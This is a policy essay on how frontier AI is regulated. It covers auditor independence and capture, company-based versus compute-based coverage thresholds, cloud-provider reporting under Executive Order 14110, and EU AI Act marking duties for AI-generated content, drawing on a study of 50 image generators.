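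Developers also have good reason to worry about security. An auditor may see unpublished weaknesses in a model or the defences around its weights, and a thief might find the audit firm easier to attack than the developer. Illinois therefore lets developers require auditors to work on company premises, and lets them restrict copying, note-taking and the removal of documents. Most of these precautions barely hinder the auditor. The limit on notes is harder to justify, because an auditor without a record may be unable to prove a finding that the company disputes. The developer could keep the notes sealed on its premises for the auditor and the Attorney General to consult later.

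Current laws address the objection about capture least well. An audit firm with four developers as clients would lose a quarter of its business by offending one. Duflo and colleagues cite research that compared credit ratings from an agency paid by the companies it rated with ratings from one paid by investors. The ratings differed more when the first agency seemed to have more business at stake. Embedded evaluators would face social pressure, since they would work beside the people they judge. Duflo and colleagues also cite research suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to remain impartial.

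Bans on payment by result and registers of approved auditors help with the crudest abuses, but Gujarat already certified auditors and limited repeat business when 29% of the readings were false. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform enacted anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, American lawmakers considered requiring companies to change auditors regularly. Three former SEC chairmen supported the idea, but lawmakers did not adopt it.

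Illinois could go further with few administrative changes. It already plans to charge large developers for the cost of administering the act, so it could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. With only a few developers to audit, it could also pay a second team to recheck a sample of each auditor's factual findings. The state would need enough expertise to choose both the auditors and the second team, and an Attorney General willing to sue over what they found.

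## Developers, cloud providers and content tools as targets

Illinois could assign auditors itself partly because it would have so few developers to cover. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) puts the number of American companies at the frontier at five to ten. Lawmakers can also place disclosure duties on companies that rent out computing power, or on the makers of tools that generate pictures and text. New York City placed such duties on employers, who are numerous and whose software outsiders cannot see.

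| | Frontier developers | Cloud providers | Makers of content tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | A handful | A few large ones and many smaller rivals | Many, often tiny |
| What outsiders can see | Released models and published reports | Buildings and power supply | The output, but often not who is behind the tool |
| Ability to leave | Low, unless they give up the market | Low for the buildings, higher for the customers | High, since an app can be run from anywhere |
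| What they alone know | Training data, internal tests, internal use | Who rents the chips, how many and for how long | How the tool marks its output and who uses it |

### Large models or large companies

Coverage under most frontier AI laws depends on the computing power used to train a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base it on the company instead. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on research into general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

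Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that laws often rely on proxies, but think the training-compute threshold is becoming a worse one. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it has more time, and therefore more computing power, to work on a question. A training threshold doesn't count that extra computing power. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the usual threshold of 10^26 operations.

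Training compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on a successful training run, 1.5 × 10^25 on an earlier attempt that failed, and 10^25 on generating synthetic data for the model to learn from. The total is 1.05 × 10^26, so a law with a threshold of 10^26 covers the model only if all three count. Two states with the same threshold could disagree about whether the model is covered, and a developer near the threshold would have a reason to choose the counting method that gives the lowest total.

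A law could avoid proxies by covering any model with a dangerous ability, such as skilled deception. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that developers would then have a reason not to look for such abilities. This seems like a serious flaw in a disclosure law, since the public depends on developers to run most of the tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also want the duties themselves to apply to the company as a whole rather than to each model. American law already regulates many banks and insurers this way, because their products change quickly and a failure in one process can make a safe product risky. A spy might steal a developer's valuable algorithm, or a new hire might sabotage its safety systems, and neither risk comes from the properties of a model. Rules tied to models must also define what counts as a "new" model, which is the difficulty behind OpenAI's missing training-data summary for GPT-5.6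 Sol. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a company would report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities it had found and how it had tested for them. It would also report major decisions between those intervals, whatever it called the resulting model.

Defenders of compute thresholds say they are practical. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that training compute correlates strongly with what a given type of model can do, and is relatively easy to define, measure and verify. A high threshold also exempts small developers, who cannot afford training runs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends that lawmakers be able to change the measure as well as the number.

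Spending may be no easier to count than operations. A company might buy $3 billion of chips and use them both for research and for answering customers' questions. Research would account for $900 million if it took 30% of the chips' time, and $1.05 billion if it took 35%. Under the sample clause, a court would also have to decide which research aims at abilities comparable to human cognition. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer the more familiar worry that a company could divide its spending among subsidiaries. They argue that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related firms as one, and that with so few companies involved, an attempt would be easy to notice.

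How easily officials can update a threshold may matter as much as which measure they choose. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, whereas California's law requires only an annual reassessment. The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities. If the government ran the tests, developers could not escape coverage by avoiding them, but the government would first need to know which models to test.

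Each test misses some developers:

| Developer | More than 10^26 operations on one model | More than $1 billion a year on research |
|---|---|---|
| Rich company whose most capable models are small | Misses it | Covers it |
| Company that trains one very large model cheaply | Covers it | Misses it |
| Small firm that modifies an openly released model | Depends on whether the original training counts | Misses it |
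| Company that uses its models only internally | Covers it if the duty starts with training, not release | Covers it |

The EU's rules are weak on models that developers use only internally. According to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. A developer could therefore argue that a model used only by its own researchers is exempt. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model privately to trade on financial markets. A test based on spending would cover that company even if it had released nothing.

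Neither test works well for openly released models, which anyone can download and change. A rich company that publishes such a model may meet both thresholds, but it cannot report what other people do with their copies. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-based regulation may be inadequate if highly dangerous abilities spread well beyond the frontier, and say they have no very good answer. They think strict rules on possessing models would threaten personal liberty, so they favour investing heavily in making infrastructure resilient to attack.

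The two tests can be combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider a law that would regulate a whole company once it had trained one sufficiently large model. California's law is similar, and applies its heavier duties only to developers above a revenue threshold. A law could also cover any company that met either test. With so few developers near the frontier, covering one or two too many would do little harm compared with missing one that hides a dangerous model.

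### What computers reveal

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed in October 2023, required reports from developers of "dual-use foundation models" and owners of large computing clusters. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, compares this category of models with the EU's models with systemic risk. Until the Commerce Department set its own definition, the threshold for a model was 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Developers had to report their training plans, how they protected the model's weights, and the results of safety tests. Cluster owners had to report each cluster's location and total computing power.

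The cluster threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster could reach the model threshold in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{10^{20}} = 10^6 \text{ seconds} \approx 11.6 \text{ days}$$

At a more realistic 40% of its maximum speed, the cluster would need about 29 days. Officials could therefore have checked the two reports against each other. If a company had declared a cluster of this size but no large training run, an official could have asked what the cluster was for.

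In January 2024 the White House announced that the government had used the order to require developers to report, especially on safety tests. The reports were confidential, so outsiders cannot judge whether they were complete or changed anything. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had adopted the rule.

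In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed separate rules for cloud providers. American providers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers, much as banks do, and keep records such as names, addresses and means of payment. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department did not finalise the proposal before Biden left office and does not appear to have done so since. The proposal rested partly on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021, so revoking Biden's order left part of the proposal's legal basis in place.

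The federal government does not seem to have replaced Biden's reporting requirement for large training runs with another general one. The state laws and the EU's notification rule apply to developers, and Trump's June 2026 scheme for examining models before release is voluntary. The government can still ask a cloud provider for records in an investigation, but it must first suspect something.

Regulating computing power is attractive because large data centres are hard to hide. They need land, cooling and a lot of electricity, and their owners cannot move them abroad when a law changes. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators can track chips and energy to see which companies are scaling up. They can also roughly predict a model's capabilities from the resources that went into it, as long as those capabilities depend mainly on the scale of the initial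 training.

A building full of chips reveals little about what the chips are doing. The same machines can train a model, answer customers' questions or simulate the weather. A cloud provider knows who pays and how many chips they use, but reading a customer's code or data would breach the confidentiality it promises. Training is also becoming harder to distinguish from use, because developers now train models partly by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the successes. From outside, this can look a lot like serving customers.

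Identity checks on cloud customers would be most useful for finding unknown developers. The government would learn nothing from having Google check its own identity as the owner of its data centres. A customer who wanted to hide could use a front company, rent from a foreign provider, or split the work so that no single provider saw all of it. Splitting a large training run is technically awkward, so the checks would still have some value. Officials could use them to find out which company to ask about a model, but not whether the model was safe.

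### Marks on AI-generated content

Content tools are much easier to test, because anyone can generate an image and inspect it. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) tested 50 widely used image generators this way in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated Content*. Ten were integrated systems, such as ChatGPT, whose makers also develop the underlying model. Thirty were apps and websites from the top results of Google and Apple's App Store, and ten were models or apps on Hugging Face.

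The researchers made at least two images with each system, usually one of "A PhD student" and one fake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then checked the files for metadata (descriptive data) showing that AI had made the images, and ran the available detectors for watermarks, here meaning patterns hidden in the pixels that software can recognise. They also read the providers' documents and any published code.

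Nineteen of the 50 systems (38%) had a machine-readable mark, but five of those marked only some of their images. Eight of the ten integrated systems had a mark, compared with 11 of the other 40. Only nine systems put a visible label on the fake photograph, and users of five of them could remove it by ticking a box or paying for a subscription.

The true share with machine-readable marks could be higher, since a provider might use a secret watermark that the detectors missed. But Rijsbosch and colleagues also counted weak methods as marks. Twelve systems used metadata, which people can easily delete and social media sites often strip automatically. The count also did not measure legal compliance, because the EU's marking duty had not yet begun.

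Since 2 August 2026, providers have had to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. Those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and the law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) confirms that this grace period has ended. Companies that publish deepfakes must also label them visibly. The maximum fine is the same as for providers of general-purpose models, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

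A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. It usually requires two layers of marking, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to Mondaq's *The EU's New AI Labelling Rules* (2026). Free-form text can have a single layer, because it may have nowhere to put metadata. Providers must also offer detection tools to users, researchers, journalists and authorities, according to Mondaq's *European Commission Publishes Final Code Of Practice* (2026). Without those tools, outsiders could not tell whether content carries a secret watermark.

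The first list of signatories had more than 180 names. By 18 November the European Commission (2026) listed 266, but only 103 had signed the section on marking. The rest had signed only the section for organisations that publish AI content, such as advertising agencies and Greek news sites. Of the ten integrated providers in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample, only OpenAI and Google were on the list. Their group of tools that did not disclose the underlying model had 15 providers, none of which was listed under its own name.

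As with the code for general-purpose models, a company can comply without signing. Adobe, for example, had not signed, but its Firefly generator had both a machine-readable mark and a visible label in the 2025 study. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that signing does not guarantee compliance either. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has at least explained how it will mark Claude's text. Nobody appears to have published a comparable count of marked output since the duty began. Rijsbosch and colleagues released their detection software, so another team could repeat the study fairly cheaply.

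### Easy to test, hard to reach

Testing a tool is only the first step in a case, and national authorities are responsible for most content tools. Sweden gave the job to its telecoms regulator only until 31 December 2026, according to *2 december* (2026) from the Swedish business site Dagens PS. The instructions for the agency that replaces it on 1 January do not mention supervision under the AI Act. The government may still assign the task, but until it does, a provider whose grace period had just ended would face little risk of enforcement by Sweden.

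Small companies also face a lower maximum fine. Their limit is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is lower, while for larger companies it is whichever is higher. An app maker with a turnover of €2 million can therefore be fined at most €60,000. Suppose marking images would cost it €20,000 a year, mostly in lost sales to customers who want images that pass as real. If the authority tests one app in 20 and always imposes the maximum, the expected fine is €3,000, so leaving images unmarked is cheaper. An obscure app also has little reputation to lose.

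Automated testing could solve this problem for a European provider. If the authority tested every app each year, the expected fine would rise to €60,000 and the provider would comply. A provider with no staff or assets in the EU could ignore the same fine. Rijsbosch and colleagues say that three of the 40 providers outside the Hugging Face group were based in the EU, although their table shows four. OpenAI and Google are also based outside the EU, but they have European business to protect. An authority might get an obscure app removed from an app store, but its maker could release it again under another name.

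Uneven enforcement also penalises companies that comply, because some customers will switch to a tool that leaves no mark. People who want to deceive have the strongest reason to switch. An unmarked picture could be a genuine photograph or the output of a tool that breaks the law. This is another form of null compliance, and the missing mark becomes more misleading if people start to assume that unmarked pictures are real.

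A duty on the companies that make the underlying models would apply to far fewer companies, since most of the apps that disclosed their model relied on Stability AI or Black Forest Labs. However, the AI Act's marking duty applies to finished systems, not models. Rijsbosch and colleagues suggest treating companies that offer ready-to-use access to a model as providers of a system, which would make them responsible for marking. Black Forest Labs has voluntarily signed the marking section, while Stability AI is not listed as a signatory.

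Signing may not be enough, because the study often failed to find these companies' watermark in apps that used their models. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can mark every image before it reaches the app. One that releases its model openly can build the watermark into the model, so that an app maker would have to work to remove it. These measures would probably get most careless providers to mark their images, but a determined forger could still use an older model that has no watermark.
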